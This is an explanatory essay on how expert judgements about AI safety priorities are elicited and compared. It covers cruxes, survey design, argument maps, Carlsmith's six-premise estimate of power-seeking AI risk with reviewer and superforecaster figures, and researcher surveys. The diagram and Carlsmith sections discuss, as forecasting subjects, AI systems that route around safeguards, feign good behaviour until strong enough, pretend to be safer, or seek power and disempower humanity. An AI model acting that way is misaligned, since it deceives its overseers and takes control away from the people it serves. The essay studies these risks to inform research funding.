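# Eliciting and recording expert positions on key uncertainties in AI safety prioritisation

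## What a crux is and how expert judgement is collected

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Researchers, and the foundations and governments that fund the work, have to divide money and careers between several kinds of project. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Governance covers laws, standards and agreements. Evaluation tests what a system can and will do, and resilience work prepares society to withstand attacks and accidents. Funders and researchers can't decide between these by measurement alone, because much of what matters has not happened yet, so they turn to expert judgement.

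Experts disagree widely about the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI (human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects). *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) opens with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of machine learning who puts it at effectively zero. A funder can learn little from the size of this gap, because it doesn't show why the two men disagree or whether resolving their disagreement would change any grants.

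### Cruxes and double cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change what a person believes about a larger question, or what they would prioritise. *Double-Crux*, an entry on the reasoning forum LessWrong, gives the example of two people who disagree about whether a lake is safe for swimming because one thinks crocodiles live in it and the other doesn't. Either would change their mind about swimming if persuaded that the other was right about the crocodiles. They may also disagree about how deep the lake is, but they don't need to settle that if it wouldn't change either person's mind about swimming.

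The word "crux" became popular through "double crux", a technique that the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) taught at its reasoning workshops and described publicly in 2016. Suppose one person believes statement A and another denies it. They look for a second statement, B, with three properties: they disagree about B too, the believer would give up A on learning that B is false, and the doubter would accept A on learning that B is true. In CFAR's example, A is that middle-school students should wear uniforms, and B is that uniforms reduce class distinctions by making it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another's clothes. Ideally, B should be closer to something observable than A is. If it isn't, the pair repeat the process from B, looking for a statement C, and continue until they reach a claim they can research or test.

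The two people first state their disagreement in concrete terms. They may disagree on a yes-or-no answer or only in their confidence (60% against 90%). Each lists their own cruxes alone, and then they compare lists. Finally, each imagines B resolved one way and then the other, to check that their view of A would change. CFAR has people list cruxes alone to avoid anchoring, where hearing another person's answer pulls one's own towards it. Designers of expert surveys also worry about anchoring.

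In *Double Crux*, the later version in CFAR's handbook, Sabien says two people have succeeded when they accept the same if-then statements, even if they still disagree about A. For example, they might agree that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying, and should not have them otherwise. Sabien calls the technique preliminary and notes that it has not yet been formally studied, so the case for it rests on the experience of people who teach and use it.

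A serious objection is that shared cruxes may be rare. On a hard question, a thoughtful person usually weighs many considerations. Overturning the most important one might lower their confidence from 80% to 70% without changing their conclusion, and the other person's view may depend on something else entirely. CFAR partly concedes this, allowing that someone may have eight partial cruxes, any five of which would suffice. The sensible fix is to treat being a crux as a matter of degree, which forecasting researchers have quantified with two measures. The value of information is how much an answer should change one person's belief, and the value of discrimination is how much it should narrow or widen the gap between two people's beliefs.

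### Empirical, conceptual and normative disagreement

People can disagree about facts, about how to frame or define the question, or about values and responsibility. These disagreements need different remedies, so if a record of expert opinion mixes them up, readers will look for evidence even when it cannot resolve the disagreement.

One empirical crux, taken from the wiki page *List of disagreements in AI safety*, is whether small-scale AI failures will come before a catastrophic one. Someone who expects early, visible failures has reason to fund incident reporting and evaluation, so that society can learn from them, while someone who expects the first serious failure to be unrecoverable has reason to fund work that must succeed before it happens. Events will eventually settle the question, but possibly too late for the answer to be useful.

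The two outlooks that Field found among 111 AI experts are a conceptual example. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, comparable to other software, and the other saw it as an uncontrollable agent, more like a new species. The beliefs within each outlook tended to go together. For example, people who expected future AIs to be "tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that humans can switch off a misbehaving system. Each outlook is partly a forecast about what engineers will build and partly a choice of category, and two people who have chosen different categories can draw opposite lessons from the same test result. According to the wiki page, some or even most disputes in the field might turn out to be confusion over definitions.

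In the comments under the essay *Some “meta-cruxes” for AI x-risk debates*, one reader asked whether it is acceptable to let humans go extinct if something more sophisticated replaces them, or whether humans should defend humanity simply because they are human. This is a normative question, so no experiment bears on it. The essayist agreed that it divides some people but doubted that many think replacement is acceptable.

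*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) estimates how common each kind of disagreement is. The study used language models to analyse 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show with many guests from technology and science. The models broke each guest's remarks on AI risk into conclusions and supporting premises, then compared optimists with pessimists on the same topic and classified each point where their reasoning clashed. For existential risk, 40.1% of the root clashes (those that would remain if any other clash were resolved) concerned causes and effects, 25.7% forecasts and 19.0% present facts. Values made up 11.1%, which leaves about 4% for definitions. Roughly 85% of the root clashes were therefore empirical, if causes, forecasts and present facts all count as empirical.

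LeCun and Yampolskiy fit the pattern. Both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from a bad failure. The disagreements between Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio are more mixed. Both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they differ on two causal questions, whether the gains will concentrate and whether displacement corrects itself without policy. They also differ on two questions of value, including whether a change that is good on average still calls for urgent action on behalf of those it hurts. In the debate about AI companions and human relationships, the share of clashes over values was larger again, at about a third, but the sample was small enough that the excess over the expected share could be chance.

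The 85% deserves some suspicion because speakers on a science-minded podcast mostly make scientific arguments and tend to leave their values and definitions unstated. The models had to infer 42.5% of the value premises and 39.7% of the definitional ones. Koçak and colleagues reply that their method recovers unstated premises, so it does not count silence as agreement. This partly answers the concern, but it makes the share of normative disagreement depend on how well a model infers those premises.

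They say that forecasts can change as evidence comes in, that research and critical tests can narrow causal disputes, and that disputes over definitions and values need translation, reframing or negotiation. Some disagreements don't fit neatly into any of these categories and can persist between people who have the same evidence and values. *Some “meta-cruxes” for AI x-risk debates* lists several that concern how to reason: whether a long chain of argument can justify alarm without empirical demonstration, how far to defer to people who know more, and how much risk to tolerate.

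### A funding choice, worked through

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A funder can spend an extra sum of money on either alignment or preventing AI-enabled human takeover, in which a person or small group uses AI to seize power. Spending it on alignment would cut the risk of misaligned AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control against human wishes, by 1% of its current value. Spending it on preventing human takeover would cut that risk by 3% of its current value. Everyone agrees that the risk of human takeover is 5%, but they disagree about *p*, the probability of misaligned AI takeover.

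Preventing human takeover gains 3% of 5%, which is 0.15 percentage points. Alignment gains 1% of *p*, so it is the better choice only when *p* is above 15%.

| A person's value of *p* | Gain from alignment (percentage points) | Gain from preventing human takeover (percentage points) | Better buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.15 | preventing human takeover |
| 14% | 0.14 | 0.15 | preventing human takeover |
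| 16% | 0.16 | 0.15 | alignment |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.15 | alignment |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.15 | alignment |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.15 | alignment |

A disagreement about *p* is a crux for the grant decision if the estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold, however close together they are. People at 10% and 25% would choose differently, as would people at 14% and 16%, but people at 20% and 40% would make the same choice. A mistake near the threshold does little harm, though. If the truth is 16% and the funder acts on 14%, the loss is 0.01 percentage points, whereas a funder who pays to prevent human takeover when *p* is really 40% loses 0.25 percentage points.

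The threshold depends on everything the example held fixed. If the money would cut the risk of human takeover by 6% of its value, the threshold doubles to 30%, and the people at 20% and 40% now have a crux between them. If someone agrees with every probability but thinks a human takeover is half as bad as a misaligned AI takeover, their threshold falls to 7.5%, and they fund alignment even at a *p* of 10%. This crux is normative, although the dispute looked like one about a number. There is also a conceptual crux, since some people may count a coup by a general with a disobedient AI as a human takeover and others as a misaligned AI takeover.

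A survey of *p* alone therefore collects only one input to the decision. It can report wide disagreement about *p* but omit the question that determines the choice, which may be how much good the money does.

### The choices in every elicitation

Elicitation is a structured procedure for getting judgements from experts, with stated questions, definitions and rules. A common definition comes from *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, where M. Granger Morgan, an engineer who works on public policy, describes seeking carefully reasoned judgements about an uncertain quantity or process, often as probability distributions. He insists that it does not replace the science. In his journal article *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), he recommends it only when the best available research will still leave too little knowledge for a timely decision, a condition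 that much of AI safety meets.

Other fields have collected expert judgement for longer. In *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021) compared 16 sets of guidelines, five of them general and 11 written for particular fields, though none specifically for health care decisions. The guidelines fully agreed on only a few points, including running a pilot, asking for reasons and using about five to ten experts. On most other choices, Bojke and colleagues found very little experimental evidence either way. An organiser still has to make at least five choices every time.

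The choice of experts has the most obvious effect on the result. Organisers often look for seniority or ask experts to recommend others. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a study in natural resource management, reports that in many domains neither credentials nor peer recommendation indicates how well someone applies their knowledge under uncertainty, and that relying on them tends to produce groups whose members are similar and share biases. Bojke and colleagues give the same warning about peer nomination and prefer recruiting for a range of viewpoints.

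A selection effect is a bias in the results caused by who was invited or chose to answer. Field's survey shows how much the mix of respondents can matter. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers gave an average of 1.57 to the claim that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, while academics gave 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and the overall average was 3.13, slightly towards agreement. If the three groups were weighted equally, the average would be 2.80, slightly towards disagreement. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh (1.57 is 11 divided by 7), so there were probably seven people in that group.

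Operationalisation means turning a vague question into one with a checkable, or at least unambiguous, answer. Sabien retells a story about a team of American intelligence analysts in the 1950s who all agreed to call an event a "serious possibility", then found that some of them meant a 20% chance and others 80%. The question "Will AI take over?" is also too vague. A usable version has to specify what counts as a takeover, by what date, and whether the respondent should assume that society makes further efforts to prevent it. Field defined "artificial general intelligence" for all respondents as systems better at science, technology, engineering and mathematics research than the best human scientists. This makes their answers comparable with one another, but hard to compare with answers from a survey that used a different definition.

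Respondents can misread even carefully worded questions. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks* reports an elicitation on two flame retardants in which the experts thought that misreadings might have influenced the answers. They also wanted an option for "I don't know" or "out of my expertise". The form offered only "very low confidence", which they considered very different.

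Experts may answer privately, in discussion, or both in turn. Discussion lets people correct errors and share evidence, but it also brings social pressure, and Bojke and colleagues caution that striving for consensus can erase real differences between experts. They ran an experiment in which participants learned from simulated data, so that accuracy could be measured, and then saw a summary of the group's answers. Those who revised their answers were no more accurate than those who did not. This result counts a little against the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously in rounds and see one another's reasons in between. However, the participants were volunteers working with simulated data, not specialists arguing over evidence they know well. The Sheffield protocol, which *Dietary reference values for sodium* sets out, combines private answers with discussion. Experts first give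 their judgements and reasons privately, and a moderator then leads them to agree on the judgement that an impartial expert who had heard them all might reasonably hold.

Organisers must also decide whether to record experts' names and reasons. Anonymity makes answers more independent, and employees of AI companies may speak more freely. However, *Critical Orientation in the Jungle of Currently Available Methods* points out, for studies of foodborne disease, that nobody can check whether an anonymous expert understood the question. Publishing names also lets readers look for conflicts of interest. Reasons matter at least as much as names for finding cruxes, because two people who both answer 10% may have incompatible reasons.

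The last choice is how to summarise the answers, and it can change a decision. Suppose nine experts give these values for *p* in the funding example: 1%, 2%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 30% and 80%. The median, or middle answer, is 10%. The mean, which is the sum divided by nine, is 20%. The interquartile range, which spans the middle half of the answers, runs from 2% to 30%. A funder who acts on the median would fund work to prevent human takeover, while one who acts on the mean would fund alignment. The 80% answer raises the mean a lot, but the median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. Any rule that combines several people's probabilities into one is a form of pooling.

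The interquartile range measures how much the experts' answers differ, not how unsure each expert is. Nine experts could all answer 10% even if each thinks anything from 1% to 50% is defensible. To record that uncertainty, the organiser has to ask each expert for a range as well as a best guess. Some evidence suggests asking separately for the lower bound, the upper bound and the middle value, because people who give an interval in one go settle on too narrow a set of possibilities.

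### Three demands of fair representation

A record of expert positions can misrepresent the experts even if every figure in it is accurate. A fair record should meet three requirements.

Each side should recognise its own view. To test this, an interviewer can show a person the summary of their position and ask whether they would sign it. Such a summary is hard to write because people leave so much unsaid. In the podcast study, 76% of the conclusions rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated and the models supplied. For Yampolskiy, the models added the premise that nobody has ever kept a complex software system free of bugs indefinitely, which he would very likely accept. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 reconstructed arguments, but the method does not involve the speakers, so it does not show whether they would agree.

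Records of expert judgement should show the spread of views. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks* observes that experts often differ more widely than the consensus documents written on their behalf suggest. A view may also matter even if only one person holds it. In that study, a few experts argued on ethical grounds for restricting the chemicals before harm was fully proven, and an average cannot record such an argument. A reader who saw only "median 10%" for the nine imaginary experts would not guess that four of them would fund alignment and that one thinks takeover more likely than not.

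Readers should also be able to see who was never invited, who did not reply, and whose answers were left out of the results. Field reports that he emailed 1,090 people, that 111 responded, and that most of the safety researchers came through the Cambridge fellowship he was affiliated with. Someone who reads only the headline that 43% of AI experts think catastrophic risks are overstated would not know that 979 of the people he emailed did not respond.

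## Argument maps and premise-by-premise probabilities

Two people who give very different probabilities of catastrophe may agree on most of the reasoning and disagree about a single step. To find that step, researchers have interviewed experts, drawn diagrams of the arguments and asked for a separate probability for each premise.

### Open interviews

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) conducted 17 interviews with AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. He chose interviews because many of the field's ideas exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at AI companies. The interviews were semi-structured, meaning he had a standard list of questions but could adapt them and follow up on answers.

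He asked what the first human-level AI would look like and when it would arrive, defining it as a system that does roughly 100% of economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a human. He also asked whether and how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and how likely that was. Then he had people imagine a world in which the AI safety community had prevented such a catastrophe and explain what the community had done. Finally, he asked about the most promising research and the community's biggest mistakes. He told people to answer from their own picture of the world rather than defer to others.

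McLean grouped the answers into themes himself and counted how many people raised each one. On several questions he also found people on the other side:

| Position | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The first human-level AI will resemble the language models of the time, such as GPT-4 | 7 | 4 |
| Takeover by misaligned AI is a credible route to catastrophe | 7 | 2 |
| Once AI can do AI research, progress will become extremely fast | 4 | 1 |
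| Regulation is an important way to prevent disaster | 7 | 2 |
| Mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering the inside of a neural network) is the most promising research | 6 | 2 |
| Campaigning for a pause in AI development is a good idea | 1 | 3 |

These counts are minimums. Not every topic came up in every interview, so "7 for" means at least seven people held the view and thought it worth mentioning. The other ten did not necessarily disagree. The counts also depend on wording. Three respondents wanted to slow AI development in some way and one opposed it, nearly the reverse of the split on campaigning for a pause.

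The interviews are most useful where people explain why they back different work. Ajeya Cotra, who led technical grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, wanted more effort on black-box evaluations, which test a model through its outward behaviour. She thought they could provide up to 85% of what is needed, while researchers had no traction on mechanistic interpretability and might not have time for a breakthrough. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, considered interpretability essential. He saw deception as the main danger, and argued that developers can't yet tell whether a change in training makes a deceptive model more or less likely. Cotra and Hubinger seem to differ on how much assurance is enough and whether interpretability can arrive in time, and the answer to either question could change which work a funder supports.

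Nora Belrose ranks the dangers differently. She put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1% and the chance of extreme, locked-in inequality at about 5%, so she favours open-source AI, which would spread power more widely. Another respondent saw the misuse of open-source models as the existential threat. Better evidence on the risk of takeover would do little to settle that dispute.

McLean acknowledges that people interpreted his questions differently and that everyone he approached already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Several respondents criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an influential organisation known for its pessimism about alignment, but nobody from MIRI was available to explain its position.

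### From a diagram to a model

Interviews produce a list of disagreements but don't show how they depend on one another. *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019) presents those connections in a diagram. Its boxes contain disputed hypotheses and the scenarios and research approaches that each supports. Cottier and Shah left out premises they thought few people in the field disputed, such as the idea that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. The arrows stand for evidence or loose support, so a reader can accept one box and reject the next without contradiction.

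One path through the diagram starts at "Agentive AGI?", the question of whether the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) will behave like a single agent in unlimited pursuit of its goals. Cottier and Shah define AGI as a system that at least matches any human at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks. Someone who expects such an agent has a reason to answer yes to "Inconspicuous failure?", the question of whether a catastrophic failure would be overwhelmingly hard to recognise or anticipate. The argument is that a goal-directed agent blocked by one safeguard will find the nearest way round it, and may behave well until it is strong enough to stop pretending. People who accept both claims have reason to demand something close to mathematical proof of alignment.

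Someone who answers no to the first question may expect a broad collection of specialised AI services, with no single agent in charge. Failures would then be easier to see, and developers could correct course as they went. This person still has to consider whether a unified agent would be so much more efficient that somebody would build one anyway. People who think "agency" is too vague for a yes or no can give a third answer, "defer". Cottier and Shah regard the first question as a strong crux for the choice between near-proof assurance and other approaches. It also bears on whether a funder should pay for new mathematical foundations or for experiments on existing systems.

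One reader of the diagram asked why an arrow ran from agentive AI to humans being economically outcompeted. One of the diagram's creators, replying some months after drawing it, said he couldn't be certain of the original reason and offered a new one. An argument map needs to record the reason beside each arrow, because even the person who drew it can forget. The same creator explained that he had left out some weaker connections because the diagram had a "clutter budget". Another reader pointed out that the diagram covers accidents with AI but not deliberate misuse, and omits social questions such as whether AI researchers will be cautious by default.

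The diagram also has no numbers, so it can't show how strongly anyone holds a view. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project, introduced in August 2021, aimed to add them. Its members expanded Cottier and Shah's diagram and rebuilt it in modelling software, so that questions could be given probabilities and changing one answer would update the probabilities of the outcomes that depend on it. They intended to fill the model with experts' estimates. They published the structure and some ideas about how to elicit the estimates, but apparently no full set of expert answers.

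Filling in such a model is a lot of work. If one yes-or-no question feeds into another, the expert has to give two conditional probabilities, one for each answer to the first. If four questions feed into it, the expert may have to give 16, and if six do, 64. Few people would answer all of these with care. An easier design is to put the premises in a single line and ask the expert for the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

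### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at Open Philanthropy, used this simpler design. It concerns one kind of disaster, in which humans lose control of AI systems that seek power in unintended ways. Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe, roughly, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures that human civilisation could realistically reach.

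The argument is about what he calls APS systems, which have three properties. They have advanced capabilities, meaning they outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans to pursue objectives, using models of the world. They are also strategically aware, which means those models represent fairly accurately what the systems would gain by having power over humans.

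Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true. The last column multiplies them up to that point.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines: it becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
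| 4. High-impact failures: some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Disempowerment: the power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe: this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for disasters that involve power-seeking AI but don't fit every premise.

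He found the third premise hard to judge because it is a comparison. He expected a perfectly safe APS system to be very difficult to build. But developers only need one that behaves safely in the situations it will meet, and they will have reasons not to deploy a system they distrust. They might still deploy an unsafe system if it pretends to be safer than it is, though he was unsure how common this would be.

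His doubts about the fourth premise come mostly from warning shots, which are earlier and smaller failures that would prompt people to act. On the fifth, he notes that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far short of the loss of all human control. He gave the sixth 95%, although he had not thought about it very much.

He puts little weight on the exact figures. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what was on his mind. He also worries that discussing the subject mostly with people who share his concern may have pushed his numbers up.

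In May 2022 he said that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he didn't publish new values for the six premises. Shorter timelines alone can't account for the change. Even if the first premise were certain, his original numbers for the other five would give only 7.9%, so he must have become more worried about at least one later step or about routes outside the argument. Readers can't tell which without the kind of information a premise-by-premise record should keep.

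Carlsmith mainly hoped to help people disagree productively, and others can use his premises without his probabilities. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sorts the evidence on misaligned power-seeking under a closely related list of claims. That list also includes situational awareness, meaning that a system knows it is an AI and knows whether it is in training or deployment.

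### Where the reviewers part ways

Ten named and two anonymous reviewers, including philosophers, forecasters and AI safety researchers, assessed the report and gave their own probabilities. The table lists the reviewers from lowest to highest overall estimate. Some did not calculate their overall estimate by multiplying their probabilities.

| Reviewer | 1. Timelines | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment difficulty | 4. High-impact failures | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
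|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous 2 | >99% | 50% | none given | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | <0.001% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
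| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Nate Soares | 85% | not separate | 95% | 95% for premises 4 to 6 together | | | >77% |

The highest estimate is nearly four million times the lowest. The median is just under 3%, a little below Carlsmith's original figure, while the mean is about 17% because three reviewers gave far higher estimates than the rest.

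Because the overall answer is a product, the gap between two people's answers can also be split into one factor per premise. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44% and Garfinkel's to 0.4%, a ratio of about 108. Alignment difficulty contributes a factor of 5 (75% against 15%), disempowerment 3.2, timelines 2.6 and high-impact failures 1.8. The other two premises together contribute a factor of less than 1.5. If Garfinkel and Kokotajlo had time to discuss only one premise, it should be the third, alignment difficulty.

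The same idea works for a whole group. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which lets us calculate how much of the variation in the total comes from each premise. A premise's share is the covariance of its logarithm with the logarithm of the product, divided by the variance of the logarithm of the product. Among the eight reviewers other than Thorstad who gave all six numbers, disempowerment and alignment difficulty each account for about 25% of the variation, timelines for 20%, high-impact failures for 17%, catastrophe for 11% and incentives for 2%. If Thorstad is included, alignment difficulty and disempowerment together account for 84%. The group is small and was not randomly sampled, so these shares can't be generalised to the field.

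The written reviews give some of the reasons for these probabilities. Garfinkel thought it plausible that developers will find it easy to select for systems that don't seek power. Wallace suspected that developers will have to learn a lot about controlling APS systems' goals in order to build them at all. Thorstad wanted a better positive argument for instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would all seek power as a means to achieve them. On disempowerment, Aschenbrenner expected humans to be able to correct failures fairly easily, with help from other AI systems and control over computing power, unless progress is explosive or many systems deceive people together for a long time. Kokotajlo, by contrast, expected society to respond badly.

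Several reviewers raised warning shots, although no premise covers them separately. Anonymous 1 gave only 10% to high-impact failures because they were optimistic that early failures would lead people to fix the problem. Kokotajlo thought that much of the optimism about AI depends on warning shots, and saw many ways that suitable ones might not happen. Soares doubted that people would respond adequately even if they did. Nanda suggested making warning shots an explicit variable. That seems to me a good design choice, because two reviewers could then see that they agree warnings will come but disagree about the response.

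A single overall figure can hide disagreement about the premises. Wallace and Anonymous 1 both estimated 2%, but Wallace gave only 10% to timelines and was fairly pessimistic about what would follow, while Anonymous 1 gave 90% to timelines and expected people to contain the damage. If both learned that APS systems were feasible, Wallace's estimate would rise to about 17%, and Anonymous 1's to only 2.5%. In the funding example with a threshold of 15%, that news would change Wallace's choice but not Anonymous 1's.

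The sixth premise also differs from the others because no event could settle it. Aschenbrenner gave it 50%, partly because the values of uncorrected AI systems might be only subtly wrong, or even better than human ones. Tarsney thought it plausible that humans ought to have handed over power in some of these scenarios. Their doubts about the premise are largely normative. Anonymous 2, who answered far below 0.1%, may have misread the premise.

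### The superforecasters

Most of the reviewers worked on AI risk or on neighbouring questions in philosophy, so Open Philanthropy also paid for an outside check. It recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, for a review by superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range predictions. The superforecasters first answered individually, in a survey much like the earlier reviewers' survey. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the forecasters could challenge one another and revise their answers, and reopened the questions for a last round in May 2023.

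Carlsmith reports the superforecasters' median probabilities in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. They were higher than his own for the first three premises (80% for timelines, 90% for incentives and 58% for alignment difficulty) and much lower for the last three (25% for high-impact failures, 5% for disempowerment and 40% for catastrophe). The superforecasters' overall probability was 1%.

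The superforecasters' first three medians multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. Their last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. So they thought it more likely than he did that companies would have both the motive and the means to build dangerous systems, but about 50 times less likely that the result would be a catastrophe. A funder who shared their view would have little reason to pay for more research on timelines, and much more reason to pay for evidence about whether societies can contain a serious AI failure.

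Their answers also show how much the definition of a milestone matters. In a separate set of questions, the superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a probability of 40%, half of what they gave APS systems by the same date. The thresholds differ, so the answers don't contradict each other, but Carlsmith doubts that the difference justifies such a large gap. The superforecasters also gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070.

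Carlsmith became somewhat more sceptical of his own view but did not change it much. The written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to defer to superforecasters on long-range questions, where they have less of a track record. He had also already allowed for many thoughtful people thinking the risk is lower. He was especially reluctant to defer on the sixth premise, which he considers largely a matter of ethics. These are fair reasons, though the concern about track records applies to his own forecasts too. He concedes that skill at forecasting may lie in how people weigh considerations, which rarely shows in what they write.

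### Whether multiplication makes the answer too low

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares calls the report clear and well reasoned, but his own estimate is about 15 times higher than Carlsmith's. Soares led MIRI, so his review partly fills a gap in McLean's interviews. Among other things, he objects to the method. People who worry about the "multiple-stage fallacy" think that splitting a claim into many steps and multiplying the probabilities tends to give too low a number, even when each step looks reasonable.

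This can happen because people find it hard to imagine that all the earlier premises have come true. Suppose a forecaster thinks that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, each of three steps towards disaster has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each step considered alone has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three together gives 12.5%. But if the first step happens, alignment is probably hard, so the chance of the second step rises to 82%, and if that happens too, the chance of the third rises to 89%. The correct answer is therefore 36.5%, almost three times as high.

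Reluctance to give extreme probabilities has a similar effect. If six premises should each get 99%, their product is 94%. A cautious person who never goes above 90% will get at most 53%, and even less if someone divides the argument into more steps.

Soares also thinks the argument is the wrong way round. Carlsmith lists things that must all happen for a disaster, so we survive if any one of them fails. Soares thinks survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. Someone who tends to give about 80% to any plausible step would put the chance of disaster at 33% if the argument listed five steps towards disaster, but at 67% if it listed five steps towards survival, because survival would then get the 33%. Lifland made a related complaint, that focusing on avoiding catastrophe leads people to underestimate how hard it is to reach a state that is actually safe.

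Carlsmith accepts that these biases are possible. He replies, in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* and in the report itself, that some outcomes require several conditions to hold, and a person who estimates the conclusion directly may forget some of them. As a check, he restated the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. He also restated it in terms of avoiding disaster and got about 95% for safety. These checks are weak evidence, as he more or less admits, because he was used to the original six premises and tried to keep his answers consistent.

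Better evidence comes from people who gave both premise-by-premise probabilities and an overall estimate. Kokotajlo's premise probabilities multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%, about one and a half times as high. The superforecasters' median probabilities multiply to 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%, five times as high. Both gaps are in the direction Soares would predict.

However, part of the superforecasters' gap could come from taking medians. For example, three people might judge two premises, with one answering 10% and 90%, another 90% and 10%, and the last 10% and 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, and multiplying these medians gives 1%. But the three people's own products are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%. This gap is larger than the superforecasters' gap, although nobody has reasoned badly.

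The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust the exact product and to suspect that it is too low, but it doesn't explain most of the disagreement. Kokotajlo and Garfinkel answered the same six questions and reached estimates that differed a hundredfold. Even multiplying Garfinkel's estimate by five would only raise it from 0.4% to 2%. An organiser can reduce the problem with little extra effort by asking for a direct overall estimate as well as the premises, then showing people any gap between the two and asking them to explain it. Good Judgment's survey included a question of this kind.

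Another problem is that the conclusion can be true when some of the premises are false. Carlsmith acknowledges this and calls an estimate built from his premises a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. Someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or deploy one that doesn't look attractive. A system that falls short of his definition might also seek power. He thinks such cases add little to the risk, and says he would be much less worried, at least for the next half-century, if he learned that any of the premises was false.

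He also leaves out disasters that don't involve misaligned power-seeking, such as AI-enabled human takeover. Lifland's overall estimates were 30% for Carlsmith's scenario and 35% to 40% for any existential catastrophe caused by AI. Anonymous 2 objected that the two kinds of risk are correlated, so estimating one in isolation can mislead. A funder choosing between alignment and preventing human takeover needs estimates of both risks, but Carlsmith's premises provide only the estimate for misaligned power-seeking.

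## Large surveys of AI researchers

Carlsmith's reviewers explained their probabilities at length, but a dozen people are too few to show how common a view is among AI researchers. Surveys of hundreds or thousands of researchers give a better estimate, though their questions are short and they collect few reasons. The longest-running one is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

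### Who answers, and which questions they see

For the 2023 wave, Grace's team emailed every author they could reach who had published at the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the journal JMLR. Of the roughly 20,000 people they emailed, 2,778 answered. Grace puts the response rate at 15% in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, because mentioning risk might attract worried people and put off others. The team also paid respondents $50 and sent many reminders.

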